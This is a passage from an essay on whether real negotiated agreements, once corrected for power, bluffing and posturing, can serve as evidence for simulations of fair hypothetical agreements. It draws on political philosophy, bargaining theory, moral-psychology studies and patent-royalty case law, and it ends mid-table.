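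Rawls presents his veil of ignorance as abstraction, since it only limits what the parties know. O'Neill argues that it also hides how people's desires depend on one another, through altruism, malice and envy. Rawls then treats the parties as indifferent to each other and gives them all the same short list of wants, such as liberties, opportunities and income. He has to add back a concern for their own descendants to give them a reason to care about the future. O'Neill objects that nobody is as independent as these parties, though assuming that everyone is an altruist would be just as false.

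Her distinction causes trouble for the 50–50 division, which falsely assumes that Anna and Ben have equal fallbacks. The Nash formula needs a fallback for each party, so a modeller can't simply leave Anna's land out of the calculation and has to give her some other number. Zero is false, since she could earn 40. Equal fallbacks of 20 or 40 would also produce 50–50. Even the 70–30 division falsely assumes that Ben knows what Anna could earn alone.

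A defender of 50–50 can accept all this and reply that treating the fallbacks as equal is a moral claim, namely that owning land should not entitle Anna to a larger share. Her owning land doesn't refute that claim, just as unequal wealth doesn't refute the principle of one person, one vote. I think this answer succeeds, but only for assumptions that someone has made openly and is prepared to defend.

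Other false assumptions enter simulations unnoticed. Suppose a modeller simulates a divorce and tells each parent to get the best terms for themselves. In a real settlement, a parent may give up savings so that the children can stay in the family home, but the simulated parent follows the prompt and keeps the savings. A modeller who attributes the difference to pressure on real parents may be partly right, but the idealized settlement is also wrong to leave out concern for the children, which the real settlements reflect.

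O'Neill doubts that there is any answer to what principles minimally rational people would choose to live by, because that description leaves too much open. She asks instead which principles everyone in a group could live by. They couldn't all live by deception, because trust would collapse if everyone practiced it, and then nobody could deceive anybody. Nor could they all live by coercion, because its victims can't act on the same principle while they are being coerced. A theorist can therefore reject Anna's bluff without imagining a fully informed Ben. This test doesn't determine how to divide the 100, though, and O'Neill accepts that principles never determine how they should be applied.

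### Domination that drops out of the model

The philosopher Charles Mills made a more political objection in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He criticized theories that idealize so heavily that they leave out actual conditions, especially domination. People who benefit from domination have good reason to be content with such theories. According to Neuman's summary of Mills's wider argument, the real social contract has often been a racial contract that organized domination, so a theory that begins with free and equal citizens may fail to diagnose institutions that grew out of oppression.

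Suppose Anna's family acquired the land by driving Ben's family off it. Setting both fallbacks to zero removes her leverage, but it also leaves out the eviction, so Ben gets half the earnings and the question of whether he is owed anything for the land never comes up. Anna might be happy to call 50–50 fair if the alternative is giving the land back. The recorded deal is worse for Ben, but it might at least prompt someone to ask why he settled for 22.

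Mills's charge is correct about that simulation, but less clearly correct about the veil of ignorance, which hides each person's identity and the particular circumstances of their society but not general facts about how societies work. Someone who knows that groups have often driven others off their land, but not whether it happened in her own society or which side her family was on, has good reason to want a principle of repair. A modeller could tell the parties more than Rawls does by including the history of the two families in both prompts without saying which party belongs to which family. Rawls's own version helps less, because he worked out his principles for a society whose members generally comply with them, leaving the question of how to repair past injustice for later.

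Mills kept the idea of a social contract. In *The domination contract* (2013), he builds on Carole Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* (1988), which inspired his own book *The Racial Contract* (1997). As Sally Haslanger explains in *Comments on Charles Mills'* work, Mills makes group domination the central fact to model, and he argues that his contract describes recent global history well, particularly the history of race. Such a contract has to fit what people actually did, because its purpose is to show how some groups came to rule others.

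That is a reason to study deals like Anna and Ben's, but it doesn't make 78–22 the right answer for a simulation of a fair agreement. A program that reproduced the deal would also reproduce the effects of the eviction, without marking them as unjust. A modeller who wants to include the eviction in the prompts has to find out about it first, and asking why Ben got only 22 is a good way to start.

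## The case for keeping bargaining power in the standard

Anna got the 78–22 split by inventing a rival offer, so anyone simulating an ideal agreement between her and Ben doesn't have to defend it. Whether her land should count is harder to decide, because she really can earn 40 from it without Ben, and some theorists think a fair agreement should reflect that. If they are right, real deals become more useful as evidence, since the people who made them also had alternatives to fall back on.

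The simplest argument for counting Anna's land is that both parties would have to accept an agreement. Suppose Anna could earn 60 alone. Splitting the 100 equally with Ben would leave her 10 worse off than she would be alone, so she would turn it down, and it would be odd to call 50–50 their hypothetical agreement.

This argument shows only that Anna must get at least her fallback. When her fallback is 40, she gains from a 50–50 split as well as from a 70–30 split. To favor 70–30, one must also believe that each person keeps what they could have had alone and that the two share only the extra. Richard Braithwaite, David Gauthier and Ken Binmore all allowed bargaining power to affect fair agreements in some form, but they disagreed about how it should and how much.

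### The trumpeter and the pianist

Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*. In a 1954 lecture, he asked how two neighbors should divide their evenings. Luke plays classical piano, Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and each disturbs the other. In the published version, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955), he used the geometry of a parabola to work out a fair division.

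Each man would most like to play alone, but Matthew would rather they both play at once than neither play, while Luke would rather have silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they fail to agree, and he gets more evenings in Braithwaite's solution. Rawls gives the figures as 26 for Matthew and 17 for Luke.

Braithwaite's method differs from Nash's, but Nash's formula and some invented numbers show how the advantage works. Say that an evening of playing alone is worth 10 to either man and an evening of listening is worth 0. Without an agreement, both play every evening, which is worth 4 to Matthew and 0 to Luke. If Matthew plays alone on a fraction p of the evenings, the product of their gains is

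(10p − 4) × 10(1 − p)

This is largest when p is 0.7, so Matthew plays seven evenings in ten. The same arithmetic gave Anna 70 of the 100, though her bargaining advantage came from land and Matthew's comes from his tolerance for noise.

Rawls objected to Braithwaite's solution in a footnote to *A Theory of Justice*. He changed Matthew into a drummer who doesn't care whether Luke is playing. With the numbers above, Matthew's fallback rises to 10, and he gets every evening. Rawls thought this result was clearly wrong. Bargaining theory takes people's preferences and circumstances as given, and he argued that it needs a morally acceptable starting point before it can be used to judge fairness. He designed the original position to provide one.

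A defender of Braithwaite could say that Matthew gives up more. When Matthew stays quiet on Luke's evenings, he loses a noisy session he would have enjoyed, whereas Luke loses nothing he valued by staying quiet on Matthew's. People often expect compensation for what they give up. But this argument assumes that Matthew was entitled to play over Luke, which Rawls would not grant.

If two real neighbors knew each other's preferences and were willing to carry out their threats, the number of evenings each got to practice would be direct evidence of a fair division under Braithwaite's approach. For Rawls, the same record could help show how much people mind noise, but the trumpeter's larger share would not be evidence of what is fair.

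### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier let people bargain with some advantages but not others. He adapted Locke's proviso into a rule that people may not better their own position by making somebody else worse off than that person would have been without them. The only exception is when they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. A surgeon can use her skill to negotiate a high fee, because her patients would be no better off if she did not exist. A kidnapper cannot use his hostage to negotiate a ransom, because the hostage's family would be better off without him.

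Gauthier's reason for the proviso was that people have to be willing to keep the agreement afterwards. In his example, masters free their slaves in exchange for a promise of continued service. Both sides seem to gain, since the masters save the cost of coercion and the slaves escape it. But once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving, because they accepted those terms only under coercion.

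Gauthier also used his own bargaining formula. Each party first claims the most it could get without pushing the other below its fallback, so Anna claims 100 and Ben claims 60. Each then concedes part of what it has at stake, which is its claim minus its fallback, and the formula makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible. Anna has 60 at stake (100 minus 40) and so does Ben, so each concedes 30, which again gives 70–30.

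The answer changes if Anna's family got the land by driving Ben's family off it. Suppose that without the eviction Ben would own the land and could earn the 40, while Anna would have nothing. With those fallbacks, the split reverses to 30 for Anna and 70 for Ben. The proviso therefore restores some of the history that Mills accused idealizing theorists of leaving out, though someone has to establish what happened and decide how far back to go.

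Even without an eviction, it isn't obvious what Ben would have had if Anna hadn't been there. The field might have been free for him to farm. Gauthier argued that exclusive ownership can satisfy the proviso if it leaves other people no worse off than when the land was common. Whether it does depends partly on the particular field.

For a follower of Gauthier, the terms of a deal are weak evidence until one knows where the parties' fallbacks came from. Two farm contracts might both split 70–30 in the landowner's favor, but only the one whose owner got the land without harming the tenant would support a simulation that produced the same split. It would also matter whether the tenant kept to the contract once he was free to leave.

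### Binmore's fairness norms

Binmore, a British economist, was trying to explain how fairness norms arose. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this kind of theory, summarizes his argument. Members of a society play a repeated "game of life", and only conventions that are equilibria last, where nobody can do better by departing from the convention while everyone else follows it. Competition between groups favors equilibria that waste less. Many usually remain, and fairness norms help people settle on one.

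Any split that gives Anna more than 40 and Ben more than nothing leaves both better off than if they failed to agree. Fighting over every harvest would waste some of the gain, so it helps to have a norm that leads them both to expect a particular split.

In Binmore's theory, people find a fair split by imagining a bargain made without knowing who will end up in which position, much as Rawls proposed. But they cannot bind themselves to keep the bargain, so anyone who could get more by walking away will do so. Binmore also thought that culture determines how people weigh one person's gain against another's, and that these weights shift over time until the split people call fair is close to the one they would have reached by ordinary haggling. Bargaining power therefore affects the result even though everyone reasons as if they didn't know their own position.

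The best evidence for a simulation of this kind would be a custom that people keep to for years without a court to enforce it. If the boat owners and crews of a fishing village have long divided the catch in the same way, we can learn much more about the local norm from their shares than from a single sale of a used car. But an oppressive custom can also last for a long time. Binmore could reply that a reformer has to find another arrangement that people would keep to, but this helps us work out which reforms are possible, not whether the old custom was fair.

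### Asking people whether power should count

In *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, the psychologists Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) tested whether ordinary moral judgments take bargaining power into account. They ran five preregistered studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They recruited 3,025 people in the United States through the website Prolific and analyzed the answers of the 2,802 who passed an attention check.

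The first four studies used the same seven stories. In one, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has less bargaining power because he loses more if nobody goes. On a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 100 (extremely appropriate), some participants rated how appropriate it would be for Frank to ask Sam to climb down, and others rated Sam asking Frank. Sam's request scored 62 and Frank's scored 39.

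The fifth study used new stories in which the characters had different alternatives. In one, two people want to enter a volleyball tournament together, but only the better player can easily find another partner. One of them has to leave the beach to register the team.

The table gives average ratings across the stories. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

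| What participants judged | Main source of bargaining power | Stronger party | Weaker party | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the other person to do the chore | Less at stake | 60.3 | 42.1 | 0.67 |
| Refusing to do the chore | Less at stake | 53.2 | 32.2 | 0.81 |
| Refusing, averaged over five moral ratings | Less at stake | 46.4 | 31.4 | 0.73 |
| Asking, averaged over five moral ratings | Better alternatives | 54.5 | 51.9 | 0.13 |
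| Refusing, averaged over five moral ratings | Better alternatives | 40.9 | 31.9 | 0.44 |

Participants were consistently more lenient toward the stronger party, but they did not admire his refusals, which they rated near or below the neutral midpoint of 50. This leniency was much weaker when the stronger party had better alternatives and only made a request. That matters for simulations because Anna's power comes from her alternatives.

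The remaining study tested whether the size of the gap matters. In one story, the weaker party stood to earn a bonus of $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000 if a business deal went through. Le Pargneux and Cushman expected people to judge his refusal more harshly as the bonus grew, but across all the stories the ratings barely changed (d = 0.06). This seems to count against the idea that people calculate a Nash solution, because greater inequality should then produce more unequal terms. But the ratings may have stayed similar partly because the chore could not be shared. Only one person can climb down the well, so if Frank should go when he has lost a bracelet, he should also go when he has lost a wedding ring.

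A more serious problem is that people may have judged these stories without thinking about bargaining. They may have thought that Frank should put in more of the effort because he gets more out of the trip down the well. Le Pargneux and Cushman take this explanation seriously, and they credit a reviewer with noting that Scanlon's theory might accommodate it, because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that the person with most at stake should act. They suggest that this rule may be a shortcut that approximates bargaining. Even so, their results don't show whether people were judging that the stronger party may insist or that the person who benefits most should do the work.

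Le Pargneux and Cushman also argue that their results are harder to explain on egalitarian accounts, in which they include Gauthier's and Binmore's theories. This argument seems hasty. Sam did nothing to Frank by dropping a cheap watch, so Gauthier's proviso gives no reason to cancel Sam's advantage. Binmore's parties reason from behind a veil, but he expected real power to shape what they come to regard as fair.

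### Bargains and gifts

In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, the same research group (Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman, 2025) asked participants for the morally best way to divide a sum between two people of unequal position. In one study, the two were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another they could trade with a third party instead. Participants overwhelmingly favored the person in the stronger position, and classic bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money came as a donation, participants instead preferred equality or gave more to the person who was worse off. The preprint, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports a sample of 887.

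*Hard bargains and even splits* extends this work to 6,304 participants in nine countries. Again, people favored the advantaged party when the split required both sides to agree, and favored equality or redistribution when a donor decided alone. One of the main doubts about the earlier result had been that it was peculiar to Americans, and these findings make that unlikely.

If this pattern holds for Anna and Ben, people would give Anna more than half of what the two earn by farming together, but would give Ben half or more if a stranger gave the pair 100, even though Anna's land is the same in both cases. A modeller who uses people's judgments as the standard therefore has to decide whether the situation is a bargain or a distribution, and AI systems will face many cases that could be either. When two departments share a computing budget, for example, an assistant could treat it as something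 for them to negotiate over or as the company's money to allocate by need.

People also disagree about what is fair. In *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties*, 378 participants chose fair divisions for groups of 2 to 18 people. A rule of proportional shares best fitted about half of the participants, the Nash solution about 40%, and equal division fewer than 10%. An average across participants would hide that most of them used one of two different standards.

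People also don't always reach the deals they judge fair. Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, studied how people divide a bankrupt estate that cannot cover everyone's claims. People surveyed about fairness preferred to divide it in proportion to the claims. People who negotiated over real money came closest to a rule that gives everyone the same amount, up to the limit of their claim. If an estate of 60 faces claims of 20 and 80, the proportional rule gives the claimants 12 and 48, while the equal-amount rule gives them 20 and 40. A simulation that matched people's fairness judgments would therefore fail a test against the deals they negotiated.

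### Compromise between equals

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compares the Nash product with the utilitarian method of adding up everyone's benefits. In one of its cases, three equal-sized groups consider proposals to make medical visits cheaper. One proposal saves each group $51. Another saves two groups $101 each and the third only $1. The second proposal has the larger total, $203 against $153, but the first has a far larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

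Moore and colleagues generated many such cases and asked people to pick the best compromise from three proposals. Where the two methods disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers picked the Nash option in 116 of 216 answers and the utilitarian option in 37. With a bar chart, the counts were 165 and 26, even though the area of the bars represented the total benefit and should have favored the utilitarian option. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task, since participants without one chose the best proposal in only 56 of 132 answers when both methods agreed on it. OpenAI's GPT-4 favored the Nash option even more strongly than people did, but it was less reliable when the methods agreed. Newer models may behave differently.

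This is good evidence that many people prefer the product to the sum. It doesn't show whether they want bargaining power to count, because the groups were the same size and had the same fallback. Someone who thinks Anna's land should give her no advantage could accept every result in the study and still aim for 50–50.

### Objections from the 2026 commentaries

In 2026, the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on resource-rational contractualism. In one, *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about the morality of two "rational" outcomes of the kind associated with Nash. Over 80% called the outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other.

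These figures show that people don't approve of an outcome just because rational parties might arrive at it. They are weaker evidence against a bargaining standard in general, because Malter and Metcalfe refer to Nash equilibria as well as Nash bargaining solutions, and the two can differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium, but two people who could make a binding agreement would choose to cooperate. There are also only two such scenarios, compared with the many in which people favored the stronger party, though two are enough to refute a claim that people always do.

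Mullen and Bauman (2026) argue in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* that a full theory of moral judgment has to address whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just, as well as what people would agree to given their alternatives. They add that people who think a procedure was fair often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject. Ben might be content with 30 after an open discussion but resent the same 30 if Anna simply announced it. A record of only the final split would not show this difference.

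Mullen and Bauman also point out that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how far others will agree with them. If people imagine negotiations from their own side, their virtual bargains may be biased even when they are trying to be fair. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory conflates bargaining for advantage, as in Gauthier, with justifying oneself to others, as in Scanlon. They think strategic self-interest alone cannot explain judgments about unequal parties.

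As a theory of how people think, Levine and colleagues' resource-rational contractualism can accommodate much of the criticism in the commentaries. If people condemn some bargains and excuse others, psychologists can study when they do each. A designer who wants an AI system to act on the theory has a harder task, because the system has to identify which bargains to refuse.

### From what people judge to what is right

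These experiments all measure a standard that people use. Showing that it is the right standard requires a further argument. Even if most people in a society think it fair for a landlord to charge more when a tenant is desperate, they might be wrong.

Moral judgments still have some weight. Rawls tested principles against people's considered judgments, those made calmly and without a personal stake, and revised each in light of the other. The participants in these studies had nothing to gain from their answers, so they met one of his conditions. But they answered short online questionnaires, and nobody asked them to defend their answers to Frank or to the weaker volleyball player. Their judgments would be better evidence if they kept them after hearing the weaker party's case.

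Le Pargneux and Cushman do not treat their findings as a defense of bargaining power. They warn that leniency toward the stronger party may help unequal arrangements persist, and that people who want to reduce inequality may have to go against some of their own moral intuitions. They also limit their claims to dealings that benefit both sides, and expect people to condemn a mafia boss who used his power for extortion.

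The example of a graduate student and her adviser shows why a match between people's judgments and the deals they make can mislead. The two have written a paper together, and one of them has to handle the tedious submission. The student needs the publication for her career and the adviser hardly does, so it seems natural for the student to do it. Suppose that students have done this work for decades because they were in no position to refuse. People who grew up with the custom might now think it fair just because they are used to it. A simulation that gave the student the job would match both what people do and what they think is right. But the match with their judgments would add little support to the match with their behavior, since the same imbalance of power could have produced both the custom and the belief that it is fair.

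## The case for using real agreements as evidence after correction

Even if the graduate student submits the paper only because she can't refuse, an observer can learn from the arrangement that she would rather do a tedious job than lose the publication. The middle view on testing treats real deals as data about what the parties wanted and what they could have done without each other. Before comparing a deal with a simulated ideal agreement, a researcher has to work out how the real conditions differed from the ideal ones and adjust the terms accordingly.

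Correcting an agreement is sometimes simple. If Anna turns out to have invented the rival offer of 56, we can put her true fallback of 40 into the formula, and the recorded 78–22 becomes 70–30. Usually nobody has such exact figures, but American patent courts have to make corrections anyway, often with a lot of money at stake. *Reasonable Royalties*, by Cotter, Golden and colleagues, cites a count of 708 patent cases from 2000 to 2013 in which courts awarded over $8 billion in reasonable royalties. The most common way to calculate such a royalty is to imagine an agreement that the parties never made.

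### The negotiation that patent courts imagine

A company that uses a patented invention without permission owes the patent owner at least a reasonable royalty. Courts usually ask what a willing owner and a willing user would have agreed to if they had negotiated a license just before the infringement began.

The standard list of relevant evidence comes from *Georgia-Pacific Corporation v. United States Plywood Corporation* (1970), in which a federal trial court in New York had to price a license for striated plywood. Georgia-Pacific, the infringer, proposed a royalty of $1.50 to $3 per thousand square feet. U.S. Plywood, which owned the patent, wanted at least $50. On the amount Georgia-Pacific had sold, its own proposal came to at most $48,000, and U.S. Plywood's came to at least $800,000.

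The court listed fifteen factors. Two concern real agreements: what others have paid to license the same patent, and what the user has paid for comparable patents. Several concern the parties' situation, such as whether they compete with each other and whether the owner normally refuses to grant licenses. Others concern the invention, including its advantages over older methods and how much of the product's profit it accounts for. The fourteenth factor is expert opinion, and the fifteenth is the imagined agreement itself. On one reading, the other fourteen are evidence for the fifteenth. The court settled on $50, but an appeals court later modified the award, partly because of the profit Georgia-Pacific could have expected.

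The imagined negotiation differs from a real one in several ways. Rooklidge, Gooding and colleagues (2017) explain in *Compensatory Damages Issues in Patent Infringement Cases*, a guide for judges, that both sides must want a license and understand that the patent is valid, enforceable and infringed. Courts also presume that both know all the relevant facts at the time. A passage in the *Georgia-Pacific* opinion compares these facts to cards "dealt face up". But the court also held that the result would depend on the parties' "relative bargaining strength". These conditions are close to those that gave Anna 70, because they rule out bluffing but let each side benefit from its alternatives.

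Cotter and colleagues recommend that courts estimate how much more the invention is worth to the user than the next best non-infringing alternative, then divide the difference between the user and the owner, perhaps starting from a presumption of an even split. If the invention saves a manufacturer $10 a unit compared with that alternative, an even split gives a royalty of $5 a unit. This makes the resemblance even clearer, because it is the Nash bargaining solution for two parties who value money equally, where without a deal the manufacturer would use the alternative and the owner would receive nothing.

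The approach gives little guidance if the owner would have refused every price the user was willing to pay. In that case there is no hypothetical agreement, but the law may still require the court to award a royalty.

A hypothetical agreement also depends on how much the parties are assumed to know about the future. In 2012, a jury awarded Monsanto $1 billion for infringement by DuPont, which never sold any of the infringing seed. The jury was estimating what DuPont would have paid before anybody knew that. Cotter and colleagues would let the imagined parties use hindsight, because they argue it gives a more accurate measure of what the invention was worth. With that hindsight, the same two companies could have "agreed" on a far smaller sum.

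### Correcting a comparable license

Real licenses rarely match these conditions. Suppose a manufacturer would pay $10 a unit for a patent that was certain to hold up in court, but both sides think it has only a 60% chance. They might settle on $6. A court that assumes the patent is valid would have to raise the $6 to $10. But if the parties had put the chance at 80%, the court would have to raise the same $6 to only $7.50. The license probably doesn't record their estimate, so the court has a good reason to raise the price but can't tell exactly how much.

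Other corrections lower the price. A license may cover a whole portfolio of patents, or include trademarks and technical support, and the court has to subtract what the licensee paid for everything except the patent in dispute. Even two licenses for the same patent can differ because the owner charges more to users who value it more. But when many companies use an invention without paying, those who do pay may get it cheaply, and Rooklidge and colleagues note that courts have suggested going above the usual rate in such cases.

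The form of payment can matter too. To convert a single payment into a rate per unit, an expert needs to know how many units the license covers and when the licensee expected to sell them. A licensee may also have paid extra for the convenience of paying only once.

Some rates need hardly any correction. In 1889, the Supreme Court described what would count as an established royalty. Enough users must have paid it before the infringement in question to show that they generally accept it as reasonable. It must be uniform, and payments made to settle other infringement claims don't count. These conditions would exclude the tenant's rent if she signed because she had four days to find a home, but perhaps not a rent that many tenants with other options had accepted.

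### A settlement on the eve of trial

In *LaserDynamics, Inc. v. Quanta Computer, Inc.* (2012), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, had to decide whether a settlement was too distorted to use as evidence. LaserDynamics owned a patent relating to optical disc drives and accused Quanta, a laptop manufacturer, of encouraging others to infringe it. Its evidence included the settlement, in which another company, BenQ, had bought a license for $6 million in 2006.

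BenQ had signed the settlement shortly before a trial in which it would have been at a severe disadvantage, because the judge had repeatedly punished it for its conduct in the case. It paid six times as much as the next highest fee for the patent. LaserDynamics had granted 29 licenses, and most had nothing to do with active lawsuits. The settlement also came three years after the date of the imagined negotiation, and the market for disc drives had changed by then. The Federal Circuit ruled that the trial court should have excluded the settlement.

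In principle, the court could have tried to correct the $6 million by subtracting whatever BenQ paid to escape the trial. But nobody knew that amount, and the other licenses were better evidence of what willing parties would pay. In an earlier case, *ResQNet*, the Federal Circuit had allowed a settlement as evidence because the other licenses had no clear connection to the patented technology. So whether a distorted deal is worth correcting depends partly on what other evidence is available.

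A researcher testing a simulation could follow the same rule. If a database contains 28 ordinary leases and one signed by a tenant facing eviction, it is better to drop that last lease than to guess how much the threat added to the rent. This won't work if nearly every tenant in the database was desperate.

### What both sides agreed to

Even a real agreement made without obvious pressure may not show what it seems to. EcoFactor, which owned a patent on smart thermostats, sued Google over its Nest thermostats, and a jury awarded it about $20 million. EcoFactor's expert had testified that three other companies, Daikin, Schneider and Johnson Controls, had agreed to pay a certain confidential rate per unit, and that Google should pay the same. In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages because the licenses did not support this testimony.

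All three companies had settled lawsuits by paying a lump sum. The per-unit rate appeared only in an introductory clause, which stated that EcoFactor believed the rate was reasonable. Schneider's license added that Schneider did not agree. Schneider's and Daikin's licenses also stated that the payment was not based on sales and was not a royalty. EcoFactor's chief executive testified that each payment was the rate multiplied by the licensee's past and projected sales, but he also testified that nobody at EcoFactor, including himself, had access to the licensees' sales figures.

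The missing sales figures were a serious problem because a $1 million payment could mean $1 on each of a million thermostats or 10 cents on each of ten million. The total was the only price both sides had clearly accepted.

Under the Federal Circuit's decision, the licenses could still be relevant as evidence of what EcoFactor was willing to accept, which is half of what a court needs to know about the imagined negotiation. Comparative Patent Remedies (2025), a legal blog, also reads the decision as saying that a licensor's self-serving statement can be relevant but is not enough to establish a rate. Two of the ten judges dissented on this issue. Judge Stark, one of the two, thought that Schneider might have accepted the rate as a way of calculating the payment while denying that it was reasonable. The majority replied that the license itself ruled this out.

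Crouch (2025) calls the settlements "performative". A patent owner who expects to sue again has an obvious reason to put a high rate in writing, and a company paying a fixed sum has little reason to fight over an introductory clause, so the contract itself can contain posturing. A language model that extracts the terms of thousands of contracts could easily repeat the expert's mistake of recording one side's claim as something both had accepted.

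### Removing hold-up

Courts have also changed the date of the imagined negotiation to remove one source of patent owners' leverage. Some patents are essential to a technical standard, such as one that lets phones and routers communicate, and their owners often promise to license them on fair terms. Once manufacturers have built their products around the standard, switching away from it becomes expensive, so an owner can demand a royalty that reflects the cost of switching. This is known as hold-up.

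Suppose a patented method is worth $1 more per device than its nearest rival before anyone adopts the standard. If the patent owner and a manufacturer split that value evenly, the royalty is 50 cents. A few years later, switching to the rival would cost the manufacturer another $9 per device, so avoiding the switch is worth $10 and an even split gives the owner $5. A license signed then would cost ten times as much, even though the invention is no better than before.

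In *Microsoft v. Motorola* (2013), a federal court in Washington State moved the imagined negotiation back to just before the standard was adopted. Cotter and colleagues cite it as one of several cases in which courts have begun to do so. In the example, this would bring the royalty back to 50 cents. The owner still benefits from having a better method than its rival, but not from the money manufacturers have already spent.

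Moving the date earlier can have unwanted effects, however. Cotter and colleagues discuss *Tights v. Kayser-Roth* (1977), where the infringer entered a fairly mature market. A licensee who helps to develop a new market can expect to pay a lower royalty, but this infringer had avoided much of that work. An earlier date would have lowered its royalty as if it had taken the risk of developing the market. Cotter and colleagues recommend checking whether the evidence reflects hold-up, whatever its date. A license signed after the standard was adopted is still useful if the licensee had not yet spent anything on the standard.

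Patent law keeps some bargaining power and removes the rest to compensate owners for the value of their inventions. A follower of Gauthier might remove different kinds of bargaining power, and Rawls certainly would, so modellers can borrow the courts' methods but not necessarily their choice of what to correct.

The methods are also open to abuse. Critics of the fifteen factors complain that they come without weights, so a clever expert can use them to support almost any award. A modeller could likewise keep correcting a real deal until it matched the simulation. Cotter and colleagues suggest that courts should, where possible, calculate the invention's value separately from the market evidence and use each result to check the other. Modellers could also commit to each correction, with the evidence for it, before they see the simulation's results.

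### Reasoning back from an agreement

All of these corrections require some idea of why the parties agreed to what they did. A bargaining model normally predicts a deal from the parties' preferences and fallbacks. Inverse inference uses the model to work backwards from the deal to the preferences and fallbacks that would have produced it. For instance, if nurses keep giving up pay for predictable shifts, they probably value them highly.

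In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) credit Levine and colleagues with the idea that people do something like this, inferring other people's preferences and circumstances by "inverting a model of agreement". Fränken and colleagues tried a simple version with OpenAI's GPT-4, now several generations old. Their simulated users played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing.

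Each user followed a hidden instruction, such as to be selfish or altruistic when making offers. An AI assistant started with a random policy. After each round, a language model read the record of the games and rewrote the assistant's policy to match the users' behavior. When all the users had the same instruction, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. When 80% of the users were selfish and 20% altruistic, about 80% of the runs produced a selfish assistant and the rest produced an altruistic one.

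The assistant learned a selfish policy from games about dollars, but the policy did not carry over when the assistant had to divide grams of medicine. Its offers moved strongly toward altruism, which the researchers had given it as a starting assumption. It also learned more slowly when users' language didn't match their offers, for example when altruistic users were rude.

This was a much easier problem than learning from a real contract. The selfish users offered nothing and the altruistic ones offered everything, so they were easy to tell apart. Both players' fallbacks were always zero, so the assistant never had to work out whether an offer reflected someone's preferences or their bargaining power. The medicine test is perhaps more informative, because it shows what can happen when the evidence is insufficient. Someone who is stingy with money may or may not be stingy with medicine, and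 the assistant couldn't tell which from games about dollars.

### One division with two causes

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, shows exactly how much an observer can learn from a deal:

P(cause | deal) ∝ P(deal | cause) × P(cause)

The probability of a cause, given the deal, is proportional to how probable the cause seemed beforehand multiplied by how likely it was to produce the deal. If two causes were equally likely to produce the deal, seeing it doesn't change their relative odds.

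Suppose the record shows only that Anna got 70 of 100 sacks of grain and Ben got 30. One explanation is that she could have grown 40 alone and he could have grown none.

Another explanation is that neither could have grown anything alone, but Ben has no use for more than 30 sacks because he can't store or sell the rest. If Anna takes x sacks, up to 70, Ben gains the full 30, so the product of their gains is 30x, which rises with x. Beyond 70, she takes grain he could use, and the product becomes x(100 − x), which falls as x rises. The product is again highest at 70–30.

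Anna gets more in the first case because she has leverage, and in the second because Ben needs less. Someone who thinks that her land should give her no advantage would correct the first deal to 50–50 but leave the second as it is. If they mistook the second case for the first, they would take 20 useful sacks from Anna and give Ben 20 sacks that he can't use. If they mistook the first for the second, they would leave her advantage in place and call the result fair.

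Need affects the Nash solution here because Ben's gains stop at 30 sacks. If Anna simply valued every sack twice as much as Ben does, that would not affect the solution. In Levine and colleagues' ten-token example, one person valued each token twice as much as the other, and they still got five each.

There are many more possible causes than these two. Even if both parties value every sack equally and neither ever has enough, Anna's share is

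50 + (Anna's fallback − Ben's fallback) / 2

A share of 70 shows only that her fallback is 40 higher than his. The fallbacks could have been 40 and 0, 50 and 10, or 60 and 20. She might also have had no fallback but convinced him that she could grow 40.

A court can call witnesses and demand documents to find out which explanation is right. A researcher with a database of recorded deals may have only the final terms, but further deals between the same people can help. Ben would get 80 sacks from a harvest of 200 if Anna's land explained the first split, but still only 30 if his limited needs explained it. A modeller can vary the harvest in a simulation without waiting another year.

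## How power, private information and posturing shape real deals

Under the Nash formula, owning land raises Anna's share by half the difference between the parties' fallbacks, or 20 sacks. Her land can explain her 70 sacks only if owning it does have that large an effect. Economists can test this by giving people real money to divide and setting the fallbacks themselves.

### Bargaining power in the laboratory

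In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had pairs of people divide a sum. Each person had a fallback, the amount they would receive if the pair failed to agree. The fallbacks changed at random from round to round, and both players could see both of them. Better fallbacks brought larger shares, but the effect was about half as strong as predicted.

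Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) report a second experiment in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*. The 176 players earned their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers for five minutes, at 15 pence a string, and then bargained over £10. Some players got shorter strings, so in about a quarter of the pairs one player earned a fallback of more than £5. That player would have lost money by agreeing to split the £10 equally.

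Half the players made one demand each, at the same time, and received it if the two demands totalled £10 or less. The others had about two minutes to exchange proposals. The table shows how much the agreed shares changed with the fallbacks, as a percentage of the change the Nash solution predicts.

| Way of bargaining | Neither fallback above half | One fallback above half |
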